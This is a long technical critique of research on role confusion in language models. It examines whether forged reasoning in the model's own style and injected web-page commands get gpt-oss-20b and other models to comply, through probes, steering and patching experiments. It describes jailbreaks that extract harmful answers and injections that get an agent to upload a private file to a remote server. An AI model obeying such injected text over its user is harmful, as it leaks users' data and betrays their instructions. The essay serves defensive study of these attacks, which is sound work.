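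If role means only the speaker, as in the narrow definition, the causal claim is informative but the elimination step fails. A template could raise instruction status directly, and instruction status could produce the compliance, while the speaker representation also shifts but doesn't cause it. A defence that corrects the speaker representation would then not stop the attack.

In another comment, Ye wonders whether splitting security and source into separate roles would be useful. This design suggestion doesn't show that current models represent the two separately, though steering experiments on other models are relevant to that question.

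Statistical adjustment won't easily remove this rival explanation. The study's regression can be interpreted causally only if Userness is as good as random among templates that declare the same role. Imai and colleagues call this assumption sequential ignorability and cite Bullock, Green and Ha (2010) on why many experimentalists find such an assumption hard to justify. They add that the standard method cannot handle a confounder that the treatment itself affects, even if researchers have measured it. Instruction status would be such a confounder, since the template can change it.

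### Ye's concession about the style experiment

Ye concedes that the style experiment is harder to defend than the one with a fixed command. Rewriting a forgery changes many things at once, so he can't fully rule out a confounder. He adds that the correlation appears only when differences in CoTness are large, which he believes is why CoTness predicts little among texts of the same style.

The concession matters because only the style experiment has the published figures needed for a Wald ratio. For the fixed-command experiment, Ye and colleagues report compliance by level of Userness rather than by declared role, so their rates don't give the cue's effect on Userness or compliance.

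### Testing exclusion by changing only the text

Experimenters can test exclusion without intervening on the activations by using several cues for the same role. If every cue works only through the representation, and the representation has a constant effect, every cue should give the same Wald ratio. If one cue raises the reading by 50 points and compliance by 51, a second cue that raises the reading by 20 points should raise compliance by about 20. If the second cue raises compliance by 40 instead, at least one of the cues probably affects compliance directly. Economists call this an over-identification test.

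Ye and colleagues did not run one, and nobody appears to have published one for role representations. The partial rewrites of the forged reasoning come closest. Comparing each version with the original gives five ratios.

| Edit to the forged text | Fall in CoTness | Fall in compliance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pronouns changed | 4 points | 3 points | 0.75 |
| One characteristic phrase replaced | 14 points | 19 points | 1.36 |
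| Five characteristic phrases replaced | 19 points | 19 points | 1.00 |
| Clipped sentences turned into standard prose | 37 points | 35 points | 0.95 |
| Full rewrite | 59 points | 51 points | 0.86 |

These ratios are compatible with a single value of about 0.9. Even the 1.36 fits if the researchers tried each version on 313 requests, because sampling error alone would then allow anything from about 0.8 to 1.9. This is mildly encouraging for Ye, though the compliance figures may again be averages over several models. The bigger weakness is that all five edits remove style, so the ratios would be just as similar if style also affected compliance directly, in proportion to how much of it was left.

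A stronger test would use cues with little in common. For Userness, these could be a plain statement of the text's source, an imitated chat format, and a conversational tone. Ye and colleagues mention that certain conversational phrases raise both Userness and attack success, but they give no figures. If three such different cues each affected compliance directly, it would be a surprising coincidence for those effects to be proportional to the cues' effects on Userness. Instruction status could still produce that pattern if all three cues raised it in proportion to Userness.

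Unequal ratios would also have to be interpreted carefully because, as Kwon and Roth point out, the over-identification test assumes that the mediator has a constant effect. A rise in Userness from 40% to 60% might matter more than a rise from 5% to 25%, so the cues should move the reading over the same range.

Kwon and Roth's own method avoids this assumption. If a treatment works only through the mediator, it can't affect anyone whose mediator it leaves unchanged. Researchers studying humans can't identify those people and have to calculate bounds, but researchers studying a model can look for pairs of prompts that contain the same command and different cues but produce the same role reading. If compliance still differs within those pairs, the cue affects compliance in a way that the reading doesn't capture. The difference could still come from a part of the role representation that the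 probe misses, so a second probe, trained on different text, would make the result more convincing.

An experimenter could separate the effect of the speaker from that of instruction status by varying both in the text. Half the templates would attribute the command to the user and half to a web page. Within each half, some would present the command as a task and others as material to read. If compliance depended on the task framing while Userness barely changed, the rival explanation would gain support. If compliance depended on the attributed speaker under both framings, Ye's narrower claim would look much stronger.

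## A replication whose steering and patching tests were inconclusive

Owain Mogford, who attacks AI systems professionally to find their weaknesses, suspected that a text's style changes the role reading and causes compliance through separate mechanisms. He rebuilt the forged-reasoning experiment for gpt-oss-20b on one consumer graphics card. He then changed the model's activations in two ways while keeping the text fixed, a kind of test that Ye and colleagues had not published. Neither intervention settled whether the shift in role reading causes compliance.

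### What the replication reproduced

Mogford found the same pattern as the original study. Text in the style of the model's reasoning had high CoTness, and forged reasoning in that style produced much more compliance than the same argument in plain prose.

He describes his effects as slightly larger than the originals, but this depends on the layer. His CoTness figure for reasoning style is about 87% at layer 8, which is higher than the middle-layer averages Ye and colleagues reported for the gardening conversation (79% for forged reasoning and 85% for the model's own reasoning). At layer 12, which he identifies as the original study's layer, his figure is about 67%, lower than both averages. He also warns that part of the CoTness gap between his styled and plain texts comes from how he built the forgeries.

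For the interventions, he used 16 harmful requests, each with a forged justification in two versions. The styled version imitates the model's reasoning. He produced the plain version by using the original study's instruction to keep the content and change the wording. Without intervention, the model complied with 12 of the 16 styled requests (75%) and 4 of the 16 plain ones (25%). In the original study, gpt-oss-20b complied with more than 80% of the styled requests, and the six models together complied with about 10% of the plain ones.

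Mogford used a language model to classify whether each response was harmful. He checked 20 of its labels by hand and agreed with all of them, so labeling errors are unlikely to explain his results.

### Steering along the probe's reasoning direction

Mogford steered the model along the direction his probe uses to recognise reasoning. If the role reading causes compliance, pushing plain text towards "reasoning" should make the model comply more often.

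Steering changed the model's CoTness reading but not its compliance. At a CoTness of about 93%, the model still complied with only 25% of the plain requests, compared with 75% of the styled ones. A random vector changed neither CoTness nor compliance, and a vector for the user role changed CoTness considerably but not compliance. The model's output stayed coherent except at the most extreme settings in either direction. Mogford initially concluded that the CoTness reading was a by-product.

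Part of this result follows from how a linear probe works. If w is the list of weights behind the probe's score for reasoning, and an experimenter adds α times w to the activations, then

new score = old score + α × (length of w)²

The score rises whether or not any later layer uses that direction. So an experimenter can match two texts on CoTness without matching them on whatever the model relies on. Mogford accepts this limit. His test could show at most that this particular direction doesn't control compliance, and some other representation of role might still control it.

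Ye, in his comments as charlescye, accepts that narrower conclusion too.

### The positive control that failed

Mogford then realised he had no evidence that his setup could change compliance at all, so he built a difference-of-means vector pointing from refused requests to successful ones. He applied it the same way as before, strongly enough to push the activations clearly across the boundary between the two groups.

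Steering barely changed compliance. Steering the plain requests towards "comply" moved the compliance rate from 25% to 19%, a difference of one request in the wrong direction. Steering the styled requests towards "refuse" moved it from 75% to 62%, a difference of two requests. The correlation between steering strength and compliance rate was about 0.04.

This makes the earlier null result uninterpretable, because a setup too weak to change the model's decisions would leave compliance unchanged whether or not the role representation affects it. Mogford withdrew his claim that the reading is a by-product.

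The control's failure is also hard to interpret, because Mogford had designed the vector to change compliance but nobody had shown that it could. If he built it from the same 32 unsteered trials, it would largely point from plain prose to styled prose, since 12 of the 16 successes were styled and 12 of the 16 refusals were plain. It might then have failed because one averaged vector can't reproduce the effect of a writing style, rather than because the setup was weak. A vector already shown to change refusals in gpt-oss-20b would have been a better control.

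*steering role confusion*, a 2026 post about later experiments on the same model, gives two possible reasons for the null result along the probe's direction. Training a probe selects a direction that predicts the role accurately, but that direction may not change behaviour. Also, a feature as varied as style may not lie along a single direction. Both explanations are plausible, but Mogford's data can't confirm either.

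### Patching the whole span

Mogford then tried activation patching, a stronger intervention. The styled and plain prompts for each request begin with the same text, so the forged passage starts at the same token in both. He recorded the activations over the plain passage and inserted them at layers 8, 12 and 16, token by token, into the run with the styled passage.

Compliance fell from 75% to 25%, the same rate as for plain text. He reports that 10 of the 16 requests changed outcome. Since successes fell from 12 to 4, nine requests must have gone from compliance to refusal and one from refusal to compliance. If patching had no systematic effect, a split at least that uneven would occur about 2% of the time, so the patch almost certainly changed behaviour.

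This shows that the activations at those layers matter, but it is only weak evidence about roles, because the patch also replaced everything else about the passage. Mogford therefore tried to patch only the part of the activations that the probe uses, which he calls the role subspace. It has four dimensions, which is enough for a linear classifier to separate five roles.

The role subspace contains only a small part of the difference between the styled and plain activations, so swapping it alone was too weak a change to be informative, and swapping everything else was nearly the same as swapping the whole span. Mogford then amplified the role swap and compared it with an equally amplified swap in a random four-dimensional subspace, but he could not distinguish their effects (p = 0.6).

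The specificity control for the whole-span patch also failed. A random change of the same size suppressed compliance as much as patching in the real plain activations did (p = 1.0). Mogford concludes that moving the activations far enough from their styled values, in any direction, makes the jailbreak fail.

The test would have been more informative in the opposite direction, inserting the styled activations into the plain run to see whether compliance rose from 25%. Forged reasoning works only if the model detects it, and many kinds of damage could prevent that. Random damage is much less likely to make a model comply with a request it had refused. If the styled activations raised compliance and random changes of the same size did not, the effect would be specific to something in the styled activations. An experimenter could then run the same comparison for the role subspace alone.

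The amplification is another problem because it could push the model to role values it never reaches on real text, where a role swap might do the same general damage as noise. Mogford puts about 95% of the styled–plain difference outside the probe's role axis. If he means 95% of the squared length, the usual way to divide up variance, the role part is about 22% (√0.05) as long as the whole difference, and stretching it to full length multiplies it by about 4.5. Patching a subspace also has known artefacts even without amplification.

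### What 16 trials can detect

All of these rates are uncertain because they come from only 16 requests. The usual formula for a confidence interval relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of large samples are approximately normally distributed. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated thousands of small evaluations and found that these intervals are usually too narrow. Even with 100 questions, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which stays between 0% and 100% and performs well in small samples.

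The Wilson intervals for Mogford's main results are wide.

| Condition | Requests with compliance | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| Styled text | 12 of 16 | 51–90% |
| Plain text | 4 of 16 | 10–49% |
| Styled text, steered towards "refuse" | 10 of 16 | 39–82% |
| Plain text, steered towards "comply" | 3 of 16 | 7–43% |
| Styled text with the plain activations patched in | 4 of 16 | 10–49% |

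The sample is large enough to show that style matters. If styled and plain text were equally effective, a difference as large as 12 versus 4 would appear only about 1% of the time (Fisher's exact test).

The experiment is too small to rule out moderate effects of steering. Compliance would have to rise from 4 of 16 requests to at least 11 of 16 to reach the conventional 5% threshold in the same test. Comparing each request with and without steering is more sensitive, but six requests would still have to change from refusal to compliance, with none changing back, which is a rise of 38 percentage points. If steering along the reasoning direction raised compliance from 25% to 45%, this experiment would usually fail to detect the effect.

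The same applies to the controls. The "comply" vector might have had a real but modest effect, since 3 successes in 16 are compatible with a true rate as high as 43%. A difference of 20 points between the role swap and the random swap could easily go undetected, so p = 0.6 does not mean that they had equal effects.

Mogford used greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs its most probable next token, so repeating a run would not add information. He would need more requests to narrow the intervals. Ye and colleagues used 313, and a compliance rate of 75% on that many would have an interval of about 70% to 79%.

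### The difference outside the role axis

Mogford thinks two of his observations still favour the by-product explanation, because neither depends on a working intervention. One is that about 95% of the difference between styled and plain activations lies outside the probe's role axis.

Even if style affected compliance only through role, we should expect most of the difference to lie elsewhere. Rewriting a passage changes its words and sentence structure, and the activations have to represent those changes whether or not they affect the model's decision. The residual stream of gpt-oss-20b has 2,880 dimensions, so four chosen at random would contain about 0.14% of an arbitrary difference on average. The 5% is roughly 36 times that share. This comparison is rough because activations vary much more in some directions than in others, but it makes 5% look less negligible.

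More importantly, the effect of a difference depends on how strongly later layers respond to it, not just on its size. Suppose a styled and a plain text differ by 2 units in the role direction and by 9 units in directions that represent wording. If the layers that determine compliance respond only to the role direction, the 2-unit difference causes the entire change in behaviour.

*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes an example of this, a small network trained to report a simple linear feature and a complicated nonlinear feature of its input. The network learned to report both perfectly on inputs it had not seen in training. In the layer just before the output, the linear feature accounted for more than 50% of the variance in the activations and the nonlinear feature for only about 5%. Yet the network used both in the same way, with one final linear classification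 for each, and that 5% was enough to completely determine its answer about the nonlinear feature.

*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) reports the underlying experiments. It distinguishes the variance a feature explains from its "computational role", meaning its contribution to the output once the network has computed it. Features learned early tend to explain more variance. When the researchers trained the hard feature first, the gap in explained variance between it and the easier feature narrowed.

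These experiments show that a 5% share is compatible with anything from no effect to complete control, so observing that share gives very little support to either explanation. They do not show that role is a small but influential feature in gpt-oss-20b.

### Prediction within one style

Mogford's other finding, that CoTness stops predicting compliance among texts of the same style, deserves more weight. This is what we would expect from a fork, in which style influences both CoTness and compliance. The original study's gradient could not be used to test this because it pooled texts of different styles.

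Ye's explanation, that CoTness varies too little within one style, is reasonable. In the original figures, compliance changed by about one percentage point for each point of CoTness. If the styled texts differ by only 10 points of CoTness, a causal chain would predict a difference in compliance of about 10 percentage points, which is too small to detect with a sample of 16.

A narrow range also weakens correlations directly. If the correlation across all texts is r, and the spread of CoTness within one style is a fraction u of the overall spread, the expected correlation within that style is

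r × u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

With r = 0.6 and u = 0.25, this gives 0.18. In a sample of 16, a correlation has to reach about 0.50 to be statistically significant. Errors in the probe would weaken the expected correlation further.

The lack of correlation is consistent with a fork, but also with a chain if the range is narrow and the sample is small. The slope would be more useful than the correlation, because a narrow range doesn't systematically change it. If compliance rose by much less than one point per point of CoTness among the original study's 313 styled forgeries, with a tight confidence interval, the by-product explanation would be considerably more credible. Probe error would still have to be ruled out, because it also flattens the slope.

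The result also may not extend to other cues. Ye and colleagues report that higher Userness predicted success in the experiment with a fixed command, even among templates that all named the user as the source.

### Doubts about the method

One commenter on Mogford's post, who was replicating the same paper for a different purpose, warned that the results seemed sensitive to details such as the dataset and the opening text of the prompt. They added that steering can be misleading if the vector is too weak or comes from poorly chosen data, and that rewriting for style had introduced many confounds in their own work. Another commenter asked Mogford to share his code so readers could see exactly what he had run.

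Weak steering is not an obvious explanation, because Mogford raised CoTness to about 93% and continued until the output broke down. Poorly chosen data remains a serious possibility, particularly for the compliance vector. He anticipated the concern about rewriting, noting that steering leaves the text unchanged and so does not need a clean contrast between styles. But his patching test does need that contrast, because the activations he transplanted came from the rewritten passages.

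Other people had similar trouble with steering. A comment under *steering role confusion*, apparently from one of the original study's authors, mentions five people who had written to say that steering didn't work. All five had tried it only on forged reasoning, not on the experiment with a fixed command.

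## Steering injected text between the user and tool roles

In *steering role confusion* (August 2026), K. Zhang, D. Lee and J. Park tried steering on the fixed-command experiment instead. Adding one vector to gpt-oss-20b's activations over an injected command raised compliance from almost 0% to almost 80% without changing the text. The three were in the July 2026 cohort of CAMBRIA, a short hands-on course in AI safety research.

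### The vector and its effect

The agent again had to summarise a web page that contained a command to upload a private file. Zhang and colleagues made two versions of the page with the same command. A declaration presents the command as user text in one version and as tool output in the other. Both declarations imitate the chat formats of other models, so gpt-oss-20b processes them as ordinary text and not as its own role tags.

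They recorded the activations over the command's tokens at layer 11, leaving out the tokens of the declaration itself, and calculated

steering vector = average with the user declaration − average with the tool declaration

They scaled this vector to the length of the model's activations and added various multiples of it at layer 11. A role probe measured Userness and Toolness at layer 14. The agent then ran its usual loop of reasoning and tool calls, which showed whether it would upload the file.

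When the command was declared as tool output, compliance rose steadily with stronger steering towards "user". Steering towards "tool" reduced compliance to almost 0% when the command was declared as user text. Each steering strength had 50 trials. Adding a vector less than half as long as the activations pushed either probe reading to nearly 100%.

### What 20 random trials can exclude

Zhang and colleagues also steered with a random vector, running 20 trials at each strength. How much this control rules out depends on how many of the 20 trials at each strength ended in compliance.

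| Compliance with the random vector | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 0–16% |
| 1 of 20 | 1–24% |
| 2 of 20 | 3–30% |
| 4 of 20 | 8–42% |

If the role vector succeeded in 40 of 50 trials, its interval is 67–89%, well above all of these. Even 11 successes in 20 trials with a random vector would have been a significantly lower rate (p = 0.04, Fisher's exact test). So 20 trials are enough to test whether random disturbance explains the whole effect, but they can't exclude a small contribution, because a random vector that produced no compliance in 20 trials could still have a true compliance rate of up to 16%. If all 20 trials used the same random vector, the interval describes only that vector.

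Steering with random vectors can change a model's behaviour. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports steering experiments on how models respond when a user disputes their answer. In Qwen3-8B, random vectors of matched length changed how often the model gave up right answers and how often it corrected wrong ones. In OLMo-2 7B, the learned vector did no better than a random one. By contrast, Russinovich (2026), in *CounterSteer*, tested a steering defence against prompt injection on five models, including gpt-oss-20b, and found that matched random vectors did not raise attack success in any of his controls.

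A random vector is also a weak control. In the 2,880 dimensions of gpt-oss-20b's residual stream, its cosine with a given direction is typically about 0.02, so very little of it falls along the directions that affect later layers. A stronger control would be the difference in activations between two declarations that name the same role in different formats, because that vector would reflect a real change in the text but no change of speaker.

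### Why this vector may have worked when others failed

Zhang and colleagues attribute the null result in Mogford's replication to the use of probe weights and the complexity of style. Their own vector avoids both problems because it comes from the same command under two declarations.

A small example shows how steering along probe weights can fail. Suppose user and tool text differ by 2 units on feature A and by 1 unit on feature B. The features also vary for unrelated reasons, with a variance of 4 for A and 0.25 for B. If the features are otherwise independent, a standard linear classifier weights each one by its difference divided by its variance, so A gets a weight of 2/4 = 0.5 and B gets 1/0.25 = 4. The effect of adding a vector of length 2 then depends on how the experimenter chose its direction.

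| Direction of the added vector | Change in A | Change in B | Change in probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe weights | 0.25 | 1.98 | 8.1 |
| Difference of means | 1.79 | 0.89 | 4.5 |

Steering along the probe weights raises the score almost twice as much but moves A only about a seventh as far, which matters if later layers rely on A. Russinovich prefers the difference of means for much the same reason, since it is the direction in which the data moves.

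Steering with probe weights can work, though. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) describes a probe for whether a user wants recognition or an evaluation of their work. Adding the probe's weight vector at layer 30 of Qwen-3B raised the share of replies that respected a wish for recognition from 65% to 98%. Because the procedure excluded layers and strengths that failed a preliminary steering check, this result provides little evidence of how often such steering works.

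The two experiments on gpt-oss-20b also differed in much more than the vector. Mogford steered forged reasoning attached to harmful requests, while Zhang and colleagues steered a command inside a web page, at a different layer and with more trials. One missing test is to steer the web-page command along the Userness probe's weights. If compliance rose just as much, the way the vector was built would not explain the different results.

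### What follows from changing only the activations

The experiment shows that changing the activations over the command's tokens, while keeping the text fixed, is sufficient to change compliance. Ye and colleagues' published experiments could not show this.

The increase is the more convincing of the two results, because an agent must take several correct steps to find the file and send it to a remote server, and general damage to the model is very unlikely to produce them.

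When the researchers steered the user-declared command towards "tool", compliance collapsed, even though the declaration was still in the prompt and the model could draw on it while writing its reply. If damage to the command didn't cause the collapse, the declaration can't be producing compliance entirely through its own tokens. That rules out one of the direct paths that the original study had left open, in which the model acts on the words "this is from the user" regardless of how it represents the command.

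### The vector contains everything the declaration changed

Zhang and colleagues go further and conclude that interventions on role representations causally drive compliance. This assumes that their vector represents role. But they built the vector from a cue, the declaration, so it contains everything the declaration changed about the command's activations, which may include more than role.

Suppose that declaring the command as user text moves the speaker representation by 3 units and instruction status, meaning how strongly the model treats the text as something to act on, by 1 unit. Suppose also that compliance depends only on instruction status in later layers. Steering with the full vector will then raise both Userness and compliance, even though the speaker representation has no effect on compliance. This is the same fork as before, except that the direct path now runs through the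 same tokens as the role representation. Steering along the combined vector cannot separate their effects. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the general form of this problem.

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) warns that a simple difference of means can pick up topic, writing style or length. The identical wording keeps all three the same within the command itself, but matched wording is not enough to isolate a concept. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) shows that a learned steering vector may change every concept at once without pairs that differ in only one. A user declaration and a tool declaration differ in the stated speaker, in what usually follows such text, and probably in whether the model represents it as something to act on.

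### Why the probe reading adds little

Userness rose along with compliance, which looks like confirmation that the vector changed the model's role representation. But the rise was close to guaranteed, much as it was in Mogford's steering test. With *w* now standing for the probe's weights for "user" over "tool", adding α times the vector *v* at layer 11 changes the score at layer 14 by

α × (*w* · *v*) + the effect of whatever layers 12 to 14 do differently

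The residual stream carries the added vector forward, and *v* comes from a contrast between declarations that already shift Userness, so the product of *v* and *w* should be positive. Zhang and colleagues themselves write that the result is expected with only three layers in between. The result confirms that the vector was still present at layer 14, but it would look the same if role representation had no influence on compliance.

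A more informative test would check whether steered text produces as much compliance as unsteered text with the same Userness reading. For a template that declares "tool", the regression by Ye and colleagues predicts about 6% compliance at a Userness of 0% and 96% at 100%. Steering produced almost 80% compliance at readings near 100%. The effects are similar in size, but the comparison is rough because the regression must extrapolate to these extreme readings and the two experiments used different templates.

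### Controls that could separate the explanations

Five additions to the experiment would narrow down what the vector does.

| Control | Result favouring role | Result favouring another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the role component from the vector | Compliance stays near 0% | Compliance still rises |
| Steer harmless commands in tool output | The model follows more of these too | Little changes, perhaps because the vector only weakens suspicion of file uploads |
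| Use other pairs of roles | Moving from "tool" to "user" has a larger effect than moving from "tool" to "assistant" | Any move away from "tool" has the same effect |
| Test commands and pages not used to build the vector | The effect is about as large | The effect shrinks, because the vector carries details of the original page |
| Check for general damage | The agent still summarises pages accurately | The agent acts on everything, or stops acting |

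The first control needs an independent estimate of the role direction. Experimenters could put neutral web passages under the model's real user and tool tags and take the difference in mean activations as the estimate. They would then split the steering vector into the part along this direction and the remainder, and steer with each separately. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) made a comparison of this kind in *Readable Before Actionable*, using patching in a different model.

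If the remainder still raised compliance, some of the role representation might have survived the removal. Work on refusal shows that this is a practical problem. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that removing the refusal component from steering vectors only partly restored the safety lost through steering. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) reports more success using optimisation to find a direction whose removal preserved safety and kept the vector's intended effect. The same method might find the direction to remove here, but that direction would need a separate test of whether it represents role.

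The opposite result would be ambiguous too. Removing the tag direction could remove instruction status along with the speaker. The design suggested earlier for separating them in the text, which varies the speaker (user, U, or tool, T) and the framing (instruction, I, or reading material, M) independently, also works for vectors. From the average activations in each of the four versions, an experimenter can calculate

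speaker vector = [(UI − TI) + (UM − TM)] / 2

framing vector = [(UI − UM) + (TI − TM)] / 2

The two add up to UI − TM, the vector from a contrast that changes speaker and framing together. A commenter on *Steering towards automated grading degrades alignment* applied this method to a vector meant to represent automated grading, separating the type of evaluator (machine or human) from the criterion (correctness or overall quality) across 48 tasks. The original vector had a cosine of 0.66 with the evaluator direction and 0.76 with the criterion direction, so it clearly mixed the two.

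If the speaker vector raised compliance and the framing vector did not, the case for role confusion in the narrow sense would be much stronger. It would still not be conclusive, because a model might infer from the speaker alone that a text is an instruction, and the speaker vector would include that inference.

Checking for damage matters most when steering reduces compliance, because an agent that has stopped acting will not upload anything. Russinovich rejected any version of his defence that made a model take no action more often than it does without an attack. He also claims that his activation experiment, which includes steering along a role axis, is the first of its kind with controls, held-out tests and a check for damage. Zhang and colleagues' vector is almost half as long as the activations, so it could push them well beyond anything a declaration produces. It would help to measure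 how far the declaration itself moves the activations and to steer by that amount.

### Reasoning style

Zhang and colleagues did not steer towards the model's own reasoning, so their result doesn't show that CoTness causes compliance with forged reasoning. They argue that a reasoning vector would have little effect if built from tags, because style influences that role more than tags do, and would introduce confounds if built by paraphrasing.

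The second concern is well founded, because a paraphrase changes so much. The first is a prediction that can be tested. Tags barely change how the model reads text that already has a strong style, but they do change the activations for neutral web text, or Ye and colleagues could not have trained their probes. A vector computed by comparing neutral passages under reasoning tags and user tags would contain no difference in style. Adding this vector to the plain versions of the forgeries would test whether it raises compliance.

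## One role direction tested in two models

The role-steering experiments described so far all used gpt-oss-20b. Russinovich steered along a role direction in that model and in Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking (Qwen3-30B). Compliance changed in gpt-oss-20b but not in Qwen3-30B.

He ran these tests while developing a defence that subtracts a fixed vector from the activations of every tool-output token. On AgentDojo, a benchmark for tool-using agents, the defence lowered attack success rates across five open-weight models from 10–49% to 0.6–7.9%.

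### A direction built from what the model did

Russinovich derived the main vector from episodes in which an agent reads tool output containing an injected instruction. He sorted the episodes by whether the model followed the instruction, not by role. He varied the instruction's claimed authority, from none to an explicit statement that it overrides earlier instructions. He also varied its voice, the requested action, and whether the user had told the agent to follow instructions found in the document. For gpt-oss-20b, he used 24 samples in 24 versions each, or 576 episodes.

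He averaged each episode's activations over the tokens of the injected instruction. From this he subtracted the average for all episodes built on the same sample with the same permission from the user. Without that step, if injections in emails about payments succeeded more often than those in calendar entries, the vector would partly point from calendars to payments. He then calculated, at each layer,

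behavioural direction = average over followed injections − average over resisted injections

The injections within each group still differ in claimed authority and voice. If firmly worded injections succeed more often, the vector will also contain the effect of firm wording on the activations. This is a concern for gpt-oss-20b, because its compliance rises steadily with the authority an injection claims.

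One of the two screening checks tests whether the direction only recognises firm wording. Russinovich left out every episode at one level of claimed authority, fitted the direction on the rest, and tested whether it separated followed from resisted injections in the episodes he had left out. Those episodes all have the same level of claimed authority, so a direction that only recognises firm wording would do no better than chance. The threshold was an AUROC of at least 0.65. The other check was whether separate portions of the data gave similar vectors, with a cosine of at least 0.70. The directions for gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B passed both checks, with cosines of 0.71–0.74 and AUROCs of 0.80–0.82.

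These checks only ranked the candidates. The vector for Zhipu's GLM-4.5-Air passed the later causal test although its cosine was only 0.31–0.33.

### Lowering and raising compliance

In the causal test, Russinovich steered held-out episodes in both directions. The vector passed only if subtracting it over the injected tokens lowered compliance, adding it raised compliance, and neither change made the agent stop acting.

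| Model | Compliance when the vector is added | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | Rises by 11–22 points | 0.042 or lower |
| Qwen3-30B | Rises by 14 points | 0.0015 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Rises from 13.5% to 55.8% | not given |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Rises from 62% to 83% | 0.013 |
| Gemma-4-31B | Stays at 100% | cannot rise |

The increases are the stronger evidence, as in the earlier experiment that steered a web-page command towards "user", because general damage to the model is unlikely to produce them. Russinovich also added the vector in GLM-4.5-Air when there was no injection to follow. The agent never took the attacker's action and kept 88.5% of its usual performance.

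The matched random vectors often lowered compliance and never raised it. On the material used for fitting, compliance under random vectors ranged from 0% to 47.7%. On another set of 141 attacks against gpt-oss-20b, compliance was 2.6% under the fitted direction and 19.1% under a matched random vector. Without steering, the model complied with 98% of held-out attacks of what appears to be the same type, so the random vector must also have stopped most of the 141 attacks.

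The fitted direction did better than every random vector in this comparison, but the p-value was 0.125, or 1 in 8, which is the lowest value possible with seven random vectors. Russinovich would have needed at least 19 to reach the conventional 5% threshold. In an early run, two random vectors lowered the agent's performance on ordinary work by 22 and 27 percentage points, while the fitted direction lowered it by 15. So a fall in compliance under steering this strong is weak evidence about what a vector represents.

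### The role axis in the two models

Russinovich also trained role probes and used them to get an axis from "tool" to "user". He steered along this axis alone and compared the effect with that of the behavioural direction.

| Test | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|
| Steering along the behavioural direction | Changes compliance | Changes compliance |
| Steering along the role axis alone | Changes compliance | No change at matched strength |
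| Userness of successful attacks compared with blocked ones | Higher at 12 of 12 layers | Almost the same |

In gpt-oss-20b, the two directions overlap substantially. Russinovich's final vector for that model blends the behavioural direction and the role axis in an 8:1 ratio, while for Qwen3-30B he used the behavioural direction alone. He gives no effect sizes for steering along the role axis in either model, so it is unclear how much of the compliance in gpt-oss-20b the axis controls, or how large an effect the test on Qwen3-30B could have missed.

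In the earlier experiments on gpt-oss-20b, steering along a probe's direction failed for forged reasoning, while steering along a difference of means worked for a command in a web page. Russinovich's role axis also appears to come from probe weights, but it changed compliance with injected instructions. This suggests that the earlier failure had more to do with the reasoning role, or with that particular setup, than with probe directions in general.

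### Higher Userness in text that still looks like tool output

Russinovich defined Userness as the probe's score for "user" minus its score for "tool", which equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. He compared the Userness of the injected text with that of the legitimate record beside it in the same tool output.

In gpt-oss-20b, the injected text was *more* tool-like than its surroundings in 96% of samples. This fits poorly with Ye and colleagues' claim that injected text ["occupies the same representational space as the trusted role it imitates"]. Yet successful attacks had higher Userness than blocked ones at every layer examined.

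The two findings are compatible because they make different comparisons. For example, the ratio of "user" to "tool" probability could be 0.14 for the legitimate record, 0.05 for successful injections and 0.02 for blocked ones. All the injections would be more tool-like than the record, but the successful ones would be more user-like than the blocked ones. With these numbers, the model never mistakes an injection for user text, but it is more likely to obey one that looks slightly more like user text. "Confusion" is a rather strong word for this difference of degree. Russinovich adds that the comparison with surrounding text can reverse depending on the material and the framing, so the 96% may not apply to other injections.

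Agreement across 12 layers is also weaker evidence than it seems. Each layer's activations consist mostly of what earlier layers have added, so a chance difference at one layer tends to reappear at the next. If the layers were independent and Userness had nothing to do with success, all 12 would favour successful attacks about once in 4,096 tries, but the dependence between layers makes chance agreement more likely than that.

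Claimed authority could also explain the correlation between Userness and success. Injections that claim more authority succeed more often in gpt-oss-20b, and claiming authority might raise Userness too. Russinovich does not report whether Userness still predicts success among injections that claim the same authority. For this model, the steering result matters more because steering leaves the text unchanged.

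In Qwen3-30B, successful and blocked attacks differed by at most 0.16 on the logarithmic scale, or about 17% in the ratio of "user" to "tool" probability. Russinovich calls the pattern in this model "inverted", which probably means that injected text is more user-like than the text around it, even though being user-like has no measured connection with compliance in this model.

### Directions that predict compliance without changing it

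Another of Russinovich's candidates was a "prohibition" direction. It separated held-out attacks cleanly, but steering along it barely changed compliance, which was 29.9% in one condition and 30.3% in the other. He concludes that the direction encodes the outcome of the model's decision, not its cause.

This result is expected if the direction is a by-product, and it shows that good prediction on new attacks is not enough to establish a causal role. How firmly the result rules out an effect depends on the number of trials, which he doesn't state. With 100 separate trials per condition, these rates would be compatible with a true difference of up to about 13 points. He also mentions that the direction might be a by-product that forms alongside the decision instead of after it.

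Parameter manipulation, a different kind of attack, raises a problem for any explanation based on the injected text's own activations. In this attack, the agent takes the action the user wanted but uses a value chosen by the attacker, such as a different recipient. Russinovich trained probes on the injected text to predict whether the model would use the attacker's value. Among injections with the same style of framing, these probes had an AUROC of 0.527, barely better than chance. Probes at the point where the model writes the value had AUROCs of 0.824–0.903.

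He found that the model typically quotes the injected sentence in its reasoning and then adopts it, writing the attacker's value about 1,300 characters into its response. The decision may therefore form during the reasoning, in which case a role probe on the web page would be applied too early to detect it. These linear probes could also have missed a nonlinear representation in the injected text.

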